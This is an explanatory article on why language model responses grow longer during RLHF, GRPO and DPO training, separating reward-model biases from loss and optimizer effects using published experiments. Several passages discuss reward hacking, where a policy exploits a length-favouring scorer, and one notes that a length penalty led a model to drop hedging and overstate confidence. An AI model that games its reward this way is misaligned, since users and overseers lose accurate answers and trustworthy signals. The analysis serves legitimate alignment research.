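# Why Language Models Write Longer Responses During Reinforcement Learning: Reward Causes and Optimizer Causes

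## What is the difference between reward-driven and optimizer-driven length growth?

A large language model first learns to predict text. Developers later train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm makes highly rated responses more probable. Responses often get longer during this stage. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Its responses grew throughout training, and many researchers read the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that some of the growth may come from the way the algorithm averages its loss.

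Length change is reward-driven when longer responses score higher, so that any competent optimizer would lengthen them. It is optimizer-driven when the process that turns scores into updates (the loss function, the estimates that go into it, the regularization, and the sampling) lengthens responses even when the scores don't favor longer ones. Both can occur in one training run, and either can also shorten responses.

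### How a response gets its length

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far, and the software draws the next token at random from that distribution. The response ends when the software draws a special end-of-sequence token, or is truncated when it reaches a maximum length. The length of a response y, written |y|, is the number of tokens the model generated.

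A model's typical response length follows from the probability of the end-of-sequence token at each position, not from a length setting. If that probability were 1% everywhere, responses would average 100 tokens, and halving the probability would double the average to 200. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cliff*, a paper on training models for mathematics and coding, that raising the probability of any other token at a position where the model might have stopped makes stopping less likely. Training can therefore change response length even if no part of the system measures it.

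The policy is the model being trained, and π(y|x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with response y. This probability is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in y, including the last one.

### Policy gradients, advantages and rewards

The aim of training is to raise the expected reward, E[R(x,y)], where the policy generates y. The algorithm cannot differentiate through a random draw, but a standard identity gets around this:

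∇E[R] = E[ R(x,y) · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

In practice, the algorithm samples responses, scores them, and moves the model's parameters in the direction that makes each response more probable, by an amount proportional to its score. Since log π(y|x) is a sum over tokens, every token in the response contributes to the update.

Raw scores make the gradient estimate noisy. If all scores are positive, the algorithm raises the probability of every response it samples, good or bad. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline, such as the average score for that prompt. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged because probabilities sum to one, which makes the average of ∇ log π under the policy zero. The difference between a response's score and the baseline is called the advantage. The algorithm makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

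The scores come from two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred response the higher score. The standard assumption is that people prefer response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the score with a rule, such as 1 if the final answer to a math problem matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. RLHF normally adds a KL penalty, with weight β, that grows as the policy's distribution moves away from that of a frozen reference model. Many RLVR systems omit this penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that one reason for using it is that a reward model is accurate only on responses similar to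 those it was trained on, and that this reason does not apply to a rule.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Three algorithms appear often in research on response length, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath et al., 2024) derives all three in the same notation.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy. It takes several gradient steps on the same responses, and for each token it computes the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model generated it. Once that ratio leaves a band around 1 (say 0.8 to 1.2) in the direction that the advantage favours, PPO clips it and the token stops contributing to the gradient. PPO usually gets its advantages from a value network, an extra model that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. Generalized advantage estimation blends those predictions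 with the actual outcome, so different tokens in one response can have different advantages. In RLHF, PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward token by token before it computes advantages.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets the result as its advantage. If two of eight responses are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward term contributes no gradient. The original form of GRPO first averages the loss over the tokens of each response, so each token has a weight of 1/|y|. It also keeps the KL penalty as a separate term outside the advantage.

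Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model and, in its basic form, without sampling new responses. It uses the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective, which is the reference model's probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled to sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts this implicit reward into the preference formula above and trains the policy to raise the probability that the formula assigns to the human choices. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly get the most weight.

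### Reward-driven change is a covariance

To say what the reward alone would do to length, one needs an optimizer with no quirks. Take the starting policy for some prompt and reweight each response in proportion to exp(ηR):

π_η(y) = π(y) · exp(ηR(y)) / Z(η)

Here Z(η) normalizes the probabilities to sum to one, and η sets the strength of optimization. At η = 0, the policy is the same as the starting policy. As η grows, probability concentrates on high-reward responses. This form is a natural choice because it is the exact solution that DPO is based on, with η = 1/β and the starting policy as the reference. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) builds a family of training methods on fitting it.

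Mean length under the reweighted policy is the sum of |y| · π_η(y) over all responses. The derivative of log π_η(y) with respect to η is R(y) minus the current mean reward, because the derivative of log Z is exactly that mean. Hence

d(mean length)/dη = E[ |y| · (R − E[R]) ] = Cov(|y|, R)

with the averages taken under π_η. Mean length rises when, among the responses the policy currently gives to that prompt, the longer ones tend to score better, and it falls when they tend to score worse.

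The derivation does not depend on anything specific to length. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a version for any measurable behaviour and for steps of any size. In that version, the behaviour becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively, under the starting policy, with the exponential of the scaled reward. Evolutionary biologists use a very similar identity, in which a trait spreads through a population according to its covariance with fitness.

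Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem in one of four ways, each with probability 25%. We can score its response with either a rule that checks the final answer or a badly trained reward model whose score is just the response's length divided by 1,000.

| Response | Length in tokens | Correct? | Rule's reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | no | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 200 | no | 0 | 0.2 |
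| C | 300 | yes | 1 | 0.3 |
| D | 400 | no | 0 | 0.4 |

The mean length is 250 tokens, and both scorers give a mean reward of 0.25. For the rule, the average of length times reward is 300/4 = 75, and subtracting 250 × 0.25 = 62.5 leaves a covariance of 12.5. For the reward model, the average is (10 + 40 + 90 + 160)/4 = 75, so the covariance is the same. A small step of η = 0.1 lengthens the mean response by about 1.3 tokens under either scorer. At η = 1, the mean is 265 tokens for the rule and 262 for the reward model, so the two runs would be hard to tell apart from the length curve alone.

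At η = 1, training with the rule has already raised accuracy from 25% to 48%, while training with the reward model has raised it only to 26%. As η grows without limit, training with the rule approaches always producing response C (300 tokens, correct), and training with the reward model approaches always producing response D (400 tokens, incorrect).

Reward-driven growth can come from a scorer that gives points for length itself, which is a fault in the reward and needs repair. It can also come from a scorer that gives points for correctness, on a problem where the longer attempts happen to be the correct ones. That scorer is working properly, and the correct answers need the extra tokens.

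The covariance has to be computed within each prompt. Hard problems tend to produce long responses and many failures, so pooling all prompts can make long responses look less accurate even if the longer attempts are more accurate on every problem. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) bases a training method on the per-prompt covariance. For each question, the method sorts the sampled responses by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter and longer halves. It then adds a length term to the reward that favours the more accurate half, or adds nothing if there is no clear signal. The method repeats this estimate as the policy changes, as it should, because a covariance that is positive early in training may not stay positive.

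For GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, Han and colleagues reach nearly the same formula by counting tokens. A finished response of n tokens contains n − 1 decisions to continue and one to stop. They weight each decision by the response's advantage and sum over a group of N responses, which gives a net pressure toward lengthening of N · σ · (mean length of correct responses − mean length of incorrect ones), where σ is now the standard deviation of the rewards. This equals the covariance between reward and length, multiplied by N/σ. They conclude that GRPO is "a faithful amplifier" of any link between correctness and length in the policy's own samples. The derivation gives every token equal weight, which holds for the variant of the loss they train with but not for GRPO's original 1/|y| weighting. It also treats all continuing tokens alike, although the policy is very unlikely to stop in the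 middle of a sentence.

The covariance formula for length may predict real training runs poorly, judging by similar formulas for the policy's entropy, the spread of its probabilities. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives the change in entropy per update as minus the covariance between a response's log-probability and its advantage, times the learning rate. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared formulas of this type with actual training and found only weak correlations. It suggests that this may be because the theory assumes plain gradient descent, while practitioners use other optimizers. The length formula is therefore better treated as a measure of the change that exact optimization would produce than as a forecast.

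Changing the reward can still change how response length develops during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports mean length under three reward configurations. With plain GRPO, responses shrank almost to nothing, which the paper attributes to terse answers that earned the outcome reward without any reasoning. A reward for the reasoning process, with no length penalty, made responses grow without bound. When the penalty was added, length stayed level.

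### Optimizer-driven change is the remainder

If two training runs use the same scorer, prompts and starting model but differ in the loss, advantage estimate, regularizer or sampling, any systematic difference in length between them is optimizer-driven.

Reward-driven and optimizer-driven growth are easiest to separate when the reward never varies. A constant reward has zero covariance with length, and reweighting by exp(ηR) leaves the policy unchanged, so any consistent drift in length must come from the optimizer. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) came close to this case by running PPO on problems that the model always failed, so every response earned −0.5. Responses still grew longer, which the paper attributes to loss minimization.

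Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, make the same distinction between reward-driven change and a length bias in the loss function, and they offer an experiment for each. In one, they trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct twice, changing only the loss. Responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, a variant that computes one probability ratio per response instead of one per token. Since both runs used the same scorer, the difference in length must come from the optimizer.

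In the other experiment they kept GSPO and changed the data. Length collapsed on mixed visual-reasoning questions and grew once they added competition-style mathematics problems. They attribute the difference to the reward, because the mathematics needs more complex reasoning. That may be right, but this experiment separates the two causes less cleanly than the first. By their own analysis, the loss shortens responses when most answers are correct and lengthens them when most are wrong. Harder problems presumably mean more wrong answers, so the new data may have altered the effect of the loss as well as the covariance. More generally, the two causes interact, so the growth in length may not divide into a reward part and an optimizer part that add up to the total.

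### Cases on the border

A KL penalty is part of the objective but not part of the reward. Under exact optimization, it sets η, which determines how far the policy is reweighted toward high-reward responses. In the example above, with the length-scoring reward model, a strong penalty keeps the mean near 250 tokens, while a very weak one lets it rise toward 400. It is sensible to use "reward" only for the scorer's output and to count the penalty as part of the optimizer. PPO implementations can blur this distinction because they include the penalty in the quantity they treat as reward.

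The distinction is harder to apply to DPO, because its reward is a function of the policy and changes with every update, so there is no separate reward model to hold fixed. The closest substitute is to train an ordinary reward model on the same preference pairs and test whether DPO lengthens responses more than exact optimization of that reward model would.

A limit on length alters both the reward and the data. A truncated response to a mathematics problem has usually not reached its final answer, so the rule-based reward marks it wrong, even if it would have been correct with more tokens. Han and colleagues note that such responses nearly always get a negative advantage under GRPO, which discourages length. The limit also removes the ends of the longest responses in the training data, so they contain no end-of-sequence token from which the model could learn to stop. An explicit length penalty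 is easier to classify, since its effect is clearly reward-driven. Liu, Yin and colleagues, for instance, subtract an amount that rises to 0.3 over the last 512 of the 4,096 tokens allowed to their vision-language model.

A weight in the loss can also be treated as part of the reward. Multiplying each response's contribution by a factor w(y), with a constant baseline b, gives the same expected gradient as an unweighted loss with the reward w(y) · (R − b). The boundary between reward and optimizer therefore cannot be derived from the mathematics alone, which is why the convention about the scorer's number is needed. Weights also do not distort every algorithm. In the regression losses that Zhang studies, any positive weight leaves the ideal policy unchanged if the model can represent that policy exactly. If it cannot, the weight affects which responses the model fits well.

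### Why the cause matters

Reward-driven and optimizer-driven length growth need different fixes. If a reward model overvalues length, developers can collect better comparisons, retrain the model, or subtract a length penalty from the reward. If the loss lengthens responses, even a perfectly accurate reward model won't stop the growth. A length penalty might hide the problem, but it would also lower the reward for correct long responses. Correcting the loss won't stop growth that comes from a positive covariance between reward and length, and that growth shouldn't be stopped when the longer responses are better.

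Developers can also misinterpret why a model's responses are getting longer. In RLHF, a developer who sees length and scores rise together will naturally suspect reward hacking, meaning that the policy exploits a flaw in the scorer. In reasoning training, the same pattern looks like progress. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, on extra mathematical text and then applied GRPO. Its accuracy and response length rose together, which could be mistaken for long reasoning emerging through training. But much of the lengthening disappeared when they used Dr. GRPO, a version of the loss that does not divide by response length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. On another small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, length rose with reward under both losses, but under GRPO it kept rising after the gains in reward had slowed. Some of the growth in the GRPO run would therefore have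 happened under either loss, and some depended on the loss. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, the comparison does not show which one was responsible.

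## In RLHF, does the reward model or PPO make answers longer?

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) concluded that the reward model was the main reason answers got longer during RLHF. Several early RLHF papers had reported this growth, and most dismissed it as an artifact of PPO. Singhal and Xu's team tested that explanation by changing one part of the training pipeline at a time, from the preference data to the KL penalty. Their results make a good case that the reward model determined whether answers got longer or shorter, but the amount of growth depended heavily on PPO's settings. They did not vary how PPO averages its loss.

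### The experiments

Singhal and colleagues used Llama-7B, a language model from Meta, and three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on StackExchange, where the answer with more upvotes is the preferred one. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of conversational replies that a model wrote under different instructions, such as to be unhelpful.

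For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then ran PPO for 150 to 200 steps with a KL penalty weight of 0.04. They started from models that other developers had fine-tuned on example answers. To save memory, they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. They ran PPO with TRL, an open-source library from Hugging Face.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
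| Mean length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The correlations are computed across eight answers to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts, so they are a standardized version of the within-prompt covariance. Because they are positive in all three settings, exact optimization of these reward models would lengthen answers, at least at first.

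The Stack figures understate the growth. Singhal and colleagues cut off test answers at 256 tokens, so a mean of 257 implies that nearly every answer reached the limit. They note that after PPO, the Stack model tended to write without stopping.

### How much of the reward gain came with length

PPO raised the average reward in every setting. To find out how much of the gain came from longer answers, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers from before and after PPO by length, in buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket, they subtracted the average reward before PPO from the average reward after it. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers. The result, which they call non-length reward gain, estimates how much PPO raised the reward for answers of a given length. Dividing it by the total reward gain gives the share that did not come from longer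 answers.

Suppose that before PPO, 80 of 100 answers are short and score 0 on average, while 20 are long and average 1. The average across all answers is 0.2. After PPO, 20 answers are short and average 0.1, while 80 are long and average 1.1, which raises the average across all answers to 0.9. The gain is 0.7, but the average score within each length group rose by only 0.1, so the non-length share of the gain is 14%. The other 0.6 came from the shift of 60 answers from short to long.

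The non-length share was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Stack's share is probably high partly because its answers were already near the length limit and had little room to grow.

The 2% figure for WebGPT is less certain than it looks, because PPO lengthened answers so much that few length buckets held many answers from both before and after training. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis on a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. The share rose to 15%, which is still small. For RLCD it was 19% and for Stack 57%.

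Non-length reward gain also can't show what made the answers longer. If a quirk of PPO lengthened them, a reward model biased towards length would score them higher anyway, so the non-length share of the gain would still be low. The measure also doesn't separate length from the information that extra tokens may carry, so a longer answer that scores higher because it covers more of the question still counts as a gain from length.

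### Rewarding only length

Singhal and colleagues next replaced the reward model with a formula that measures nothing but length:

R*(y) = 1 − | |y|/L − 1 |

The reward is highest when the answer is exactly L tokens long and decreases evenly as the answer gets shorter or longer. L is 156 for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack.

In the AlpacaFarm evaluation, OpenAI models stood in for human annotators. On WebGPT, they preferred the length-trained model's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO with the learned reward model. The length-only reward did slightly better than the learned one on the other two datasets, with 64% against 63% on RLCD and 59% against 58% on Stack.

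On two of the three datasets, PPO with a length reward improved something besides length, at least in the judges' view. Singhal and colleagues tested whether the judges just liked long answers by sampling eight answers from the starting model and choosing the longest. On WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons with ordinary samples from the same model. The model trained with the length reward did better with an average of only 118 tokens. RLCD showed the same pattern, but on Stack, choosing the longest answer worked almost as well as training.

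Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is responsible. Padding an answer with repetition would move the policy far from the starting model, so writing more descriptively may be the lowest-penalty way to lengthen it. When they removed the penalty, WebGPT answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate dropped to 53%.

By these win rates, the learned reward models are hardly better than a formula that ignores the content of the answer. The answer lengths are better evidence of what causes length growth. PPO took WebGPT answers to 230 tokens with the learned reward model but only 118 with the length formula, so PPO does not drive answers to 230 tokens regardless of the reward. The comparison can't show exactly how much of the growth the reward model causes, because the two rewards also differ in scale and the formula stops rewarding extra length at 156 tokens.

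### Changing PPO

If length growth were an artifact of PPO, changing PPO should remove it. Singhal and colleagues tried four interventions with the original reward models:

- They tripled the weight of the KL penalty, from 0.04 to 0.12.
- They rescaled the rewards by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation.
- They discarded answers more than 24 tokens longer than the starting average and filled the gaps with other answers from the same batch.
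- They added a length term to the reward, σ(1 − |y|/N), where N is roughly the starting average length and σ is a running standard deviation of the rewards.

| Mean length (tokens) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Rescaled rewards | 128 | 249 | 82 |
| Long answers discarded | 127 | failed | failed |
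| Length term in the reward | failed | failed | 72 |

Four of the six runs that directly discouraged long answers failed, meaning the reward did not rise during training. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign of how much PPO relied on length to raise the reward. In every run that worked, answers still ended up longer than before PPO, and the reward was lower than with standard PPO. The balance between reward gains from length and other reward gains also stayed similar. Because these interventions mostly made PPO do less of the same thing, Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause in the reward model.

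That inference is reasonable, but the WebGPT results also show how much PPO matters. With the reward model unchanged, tripling the KL weight cut the growth in answer length from 130 tokens to 20. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect on the ideal policy as dividing the KL weight by that constant. Changing the KL weight and rescaling the rewards both leave the reward model's ranking of answers alone, but change how far the policy moves toward the highly ranked ones. A reward model that favours length can therefore increase it slightly or more than double it, depending on the optimizer.

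RLCD does not fit this account neatly, because its answers were slightly longer under the stronger penalty. The length term changes the reward, so it does not test PPO. But it shows that changing the reward while leaving PPO otherwise unchanged reduced the growth in RLCD's answers from 35 tokens to 13.

### Changing the reward model

Singhal and colleagues also kept PPO fixed and changed how they trained the reward model. One method balanced the preference data by length. For each difference in length, such as 20 tokens, they compared the number of pairs in which the preferred answer was longer with the number in which it was shorter, and dropped pairs from the larger group until the two matched. Another method added pairs in which a poor answer to the right question beats a good answer to a different question, which teaches the reward model to score relevant answers higher. A third method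 trained only on the pairs that an earlier reward model had scored with low confidence, roughly half of the data.

Each cell below gives the correlation between reward and length, followed by the mean length after PPO.

| Reward model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.72, 230 tokens | 0.55, 257 tokens | 0.67, 94 tokens |
| Balanced data | −0.13, failed | −0.09, 148 tokens | 0.62, 82 tokens |
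| Added mismatched pairs | 0.35, 139 tokens | 0.37, 256 tokens | 0.43, 112 tokens |
| Uncertain pairs only | 0.67, 141 tokens | 0.31, 244 tokens | 0.57, 97 tokens |

With the balanced Stack data, PPO shortened answers from 203 tokens to 148, and the judges preferred them to those from standard PPO 57% of the time. None of the interventions on PPO had brought length below its starting point. The drop suggests that PPO does not always push answers to grow.

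An experiment in the appendix also suggests that longer answers come from the reward model rather than from PPO itself. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness instead of helpfulness. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length, perhaps because a short refusal is often the safest answer. PPO with this reward model did not lengthen answers.

Balancing worked less well on WebGPT and RLCD. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model picked the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing, and PPO failed. Lamparth and colleagues note that when Bu and colleagues later used the same method on the same dataset, accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, so the near-chance accuracy may not be typical. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation.

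Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' predictions on individual pairs over several rounds of training to understand why a length bias could survive balanced data. For most pairs, the two answers' scores stayed close, which suggests that the reward models learned little from them. When the scores differed widely, the longer answer usually scored higher, even when the reward model was confidently wrong. Length seems to have been one of the few patterns that the reward models could learn easily. This would explain how data in which the longer answer wins only 56% of the time can produce a reward model whose scores have a 0.72 correlation with length.

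Their case against the reward model rests on three findings. The reward model strongly prefers longer answers, changing PPO did not eliminate the growth in length, and answers did not get longer in the two runs with a reward model that lacked this preference. Those two runs are the best evidence because they changed the reward but not the optimizer.

However, the correlation does not predict how much answers will grow. On WebGPT, training on uncertain pairs barely lowered the correlation, from 0.72 to 0.67, but cut the growth from 130 tokens to 41. On RLCD, adding mismatched pairs lowered the correlation to 0.43, yet answers got longer than under standard PPO. One possible reason is that a correlation ignores how widely the scores vary. A reward model trained on uncertain pairs may give all answers similar scores, and the small differences would have little effect against an unchanged KL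 penalty. The correlation can also change as the policy starts writing different answers.

Another attempt to fix the reward model also had mixed results. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) describes a reward model with two parts, one of which learns the length bias so that the other can learn what people value. PPO with the corrected reward model reduced mean output length from 689 to 586 for an Alpaca model, but only from 513 to 507 for a BLOOMZ model.

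### What the study could not rule out

Singhal and colleagues used the same form of PPO loss in all their PPO runs. Liu, Chen and colleagues later listed TRL's PPO loss among several that divide by response length, which may itself affect how long answers become. If the version Singhal and colleagues used also did this, all their PPO runs shared any resulting bias, and comparing the runs would not reveal it. The growth that remained after each change to PPO could then have come from the reward model, the loss or both. The balanced Stack run and the harmlessness run suggest that the loss did not add a large, constant push toward longer answers, but they can't rule out a push that depends on the rewards.

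The length limit raises another problem, which Singhal and colleagues do not discuss. They capped answers at 156 tokens during PPO training on WebGPT, but the trained model averaged 230 tokens when they allowed 256 at test time. The reward model never scored anything past token 156 during PPO, so it can't have directly favoured a 230-token answer over a 160-token one.

Longer answers probably scored better up to the cap, so PPO made the end-of-sequence token less probable. The policy also likely never learned to stop beyond the cap, because training answers were cut off there. If so, the reward model explains the growth up to the cap, but the growth beyond it also depends on truncation. This matters because WebGPT has the largest length increase in the study and supplies much of the evidence about how large the increase is.

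Answers can also grow without PPO. When Singhal and colleagues trained on the same preference data with DPO instead, mean length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. These increases were smaller than those with PPO. In *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), an account of training the ChatGLM assistant, DPO added more length than PPO did, 110 tokens compared with 75. The size of the increase evidently varies with the algorithm, but neither comparison isolates PPO's contribution, because switching to DPO also changes the reward.

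### Removing a measured length bias may not stop the growth

The balanced Stack result suggests the simple remedy of removing the correlation between reward and length before training the policy. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this can fail because developers measure the correlation on one set of responses while the optimizer trains the policy on another.

They tested a published correction that estimates how a reward model's score varies with response length and subtracts that trend. They generated 64 responses to each prompt, scored them with five reward models and selected each model's highest-scoring response. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled responses to all prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation rose slightly,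 from 0.103 to 0.116.

The second measurement is the relevant one because selection only compares responses to the same prompt. The direction of the bias also changed. After the correction, four of the five reward models favoured shorter responses on AlpacaEval, and all five favoured longer ones on grade-school math problems. A different correction, based on long and short responses to the same prompt, did bring the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five on AlpacaEval. These tests used selection from a fixed set of responses, not PPO.

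Singhal and colleagues measured correlations within prompts, so they avoided the pooling problem. But even a correct within-prompt measurement can mislead if the responses come from a different policy. Lamparth and colleagues show this with a simplified model in which a response has three numerical features. Call them length, confident tone and quality. The original reward is their sum, and the developer removes length from it, leaving

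R′ = tone + quality

In the data the developer uses for checking, the three features are independent, so R′ has no correlation with length. In the policy's own responses, they may be related. If the features follow a normal distribution, exact optimization with KL weight β changes mean length by

[ Cov(length, tone) + Cov(length, quality) ] / β

where the covariances come from the reference policy. This is the earlier covariance rule with η = 1/β. In one of their examples, the covariance with tone is 1/2 and the covariance with quality is a small positive number, so responses still get longer even though R′ contains no length term. In another, the covariances are 0 and −1/2, and the same reward makes responses shorter. Nothing in the developer's data distinguishes the two cases. The correction has to be checked on responses from the policy that will be trained, and ideally again after training.

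Even when a correction shortens responses, the policy may exploit the reward model in some other way. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. With the strongest penalty, responses averaged 170 tokens, compared with 204 without a penalty, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, was 41% instead of 56%, and the model's average stated confidence was 84% instead of 80%. They suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words and tends to lower reward model scores.

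## Why does DPO produce longer answers than its training data?

DPO lengthens answers even though it has no separate reward model and, in its basic form, never samples from the policy during training. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human comparisons. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH), preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In TL;DR, a collection of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2.

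Most of the growth in length on HH came early. Within the first 10% of an epoch (one pass through the data), answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's. The model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at about that point, and further training made the answers longer without raising the win rate.

The labels slightly favour long answers, and DPO may amplify that preference. Park and colleagues think DPO also extrapolates badly to answers unlike those in the data. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the effect to DPO's loss, which adds up a score for each token.

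### The implicit reward is a sum over tokens

DPO's reward is β log(π/π_ref) plus β log Z(x), a term that cancels between two answers to the same prompt. Since an answer's probability is a product over its tokens, what remains is a sum:

r(x,y) = β · Σₜ log [ π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / π_ref(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) ]

For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the DPO loss is −log σ(Δ), where Δ = r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l).

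Suppose β is 0.1 and the log ratio averages 0.05 per token in both answers. A chosen answer of 200 tokens then has an implicit reward of 1.0, and a rejected answer of 100 tokens has 0.5. The difference of 0.5 comes entirely from length. Lu and colleagues call the reward overestimated in this case, and underestimated when the chosen answer is the shorter one.

The gradient of the loss is

−β · σ(−Δ) · [ Σₜ ∇ log π(y_w,t) − Σₜ ∇ log π(y_l,t) ]

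Each update therefore raises the probability of every token in the chosen answer and lowers that of every token in the rejected one. The factor σ(−Δ) sets the pair's weight in the update.

| Chosen (tokens) | Rejected (tokens) | Δ | Loss | Weight σ(−Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 150 | 150 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 200 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

Lu and colleagues argue that DPO learns to prefer long answers because overestimated rewards contribute more to the gradient. A long chosen answer does contribute more tokens, but its pair gets a smaller weight because the implicit reward already ranks it correctly. If a dataset had equal numbers of pairs like those in the first and last rows, the pairs that train the model to be brief would get more weight.

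The example also assumes positive log ratios, but in practice they can be negative. Developers often fine-tune a model on the chosen answers before DPO, and *From r to Q* (2024) shows that the implicit rewards of those answers must then fall on average. With a log ratio of −0.05 per token, the weights in the table swap, and the pair with the long chosen answer counts more. The sum can therefore push the model toward longer or shorter answers. At the first step it doesn't affect the weights, because the policy equals the reference and every log ratio is zero.

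DPO's derivation correctly uses a sum over tokens. Under the exact solution, two equally good answers have the same total log ratio, so the longer one has a smaller average per token. The bias in the example arises only if training doesn't produce this smaller average.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive a length bias differently, by differentiating the loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities. The derivative is larger for the less probable answer, which is usually the longer one. On their account, DPO mainly promotes the chosen answer when it is long. When the rejected answer is long, DPO mainly suppresses it, which need not make the short chosen answer more likely. However, training changes the model's parameters, and the gradient with respect to the parameters gives the two log-probabilities equal and opposite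 weights, as the formula above shows, so the asymmetry largely disappears.

Their remedy may still work for other reasons. It gives full weight to tokens up to the length of the shorter answer and less weight to the longer answer's remaining tokens. Across three model families, it produced answers 10–40% shorter than DPO's.

### A small preference in the labels can double the length

The simplest explanation is that the chosen answers are longer than the rejected ones. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, attributes the growth to this difference, because the gradient encourages verbosity if chosen answers are systematically longer. A rough calculation suggests that even a gap of 3.9 tokens could be enough to double the length of an answer.

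Suppose the reference model generates both answers in each pair independently, and people choose between them according to the standard preference formula. When the rewards r₁ and r₂ are close, people choose answer 1 with probability of about 1/2 + (r₁ − r₂)/4. Averaging the length difference over many pairs gives

mean length of chosen − mean length of rejected ≈ Cov(|y|, r)

Optimizing the same reward exactly changes mean length by about Cov(|y|, r)/β, so the expected growth is the gap in the data divided by β.

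For HH, a gap of 3.9 tokens implies growth of 39 tokens at β = 0.1 and 78 tokens at β = 0.05, which would double the length. For TL;DR, where answers are about 37 tokens long, the gap of 2.7 tokens implies growth of 27 and 54 tokens at the same values of β. These figures are only indicative, because Pythia did not write the answers in the datasets and the formula assumes that the covariance stays constant as the policy moves. But exact optimization of a reward learned from the same labels could produce growth of this size, so growth far beyond the gap in the data is not by itself evidence of a flaw in DPO.

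DPO also seems to increase length more than other features that people like equally. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 people. They favoured long answers and answers with Markdown formatting about equally, with log-odds of 0.99 and 0.98. DPO added 96 tokens to the average answer but raised the share of formatted answers only from 58% to 62%, a change within the variation between runs.

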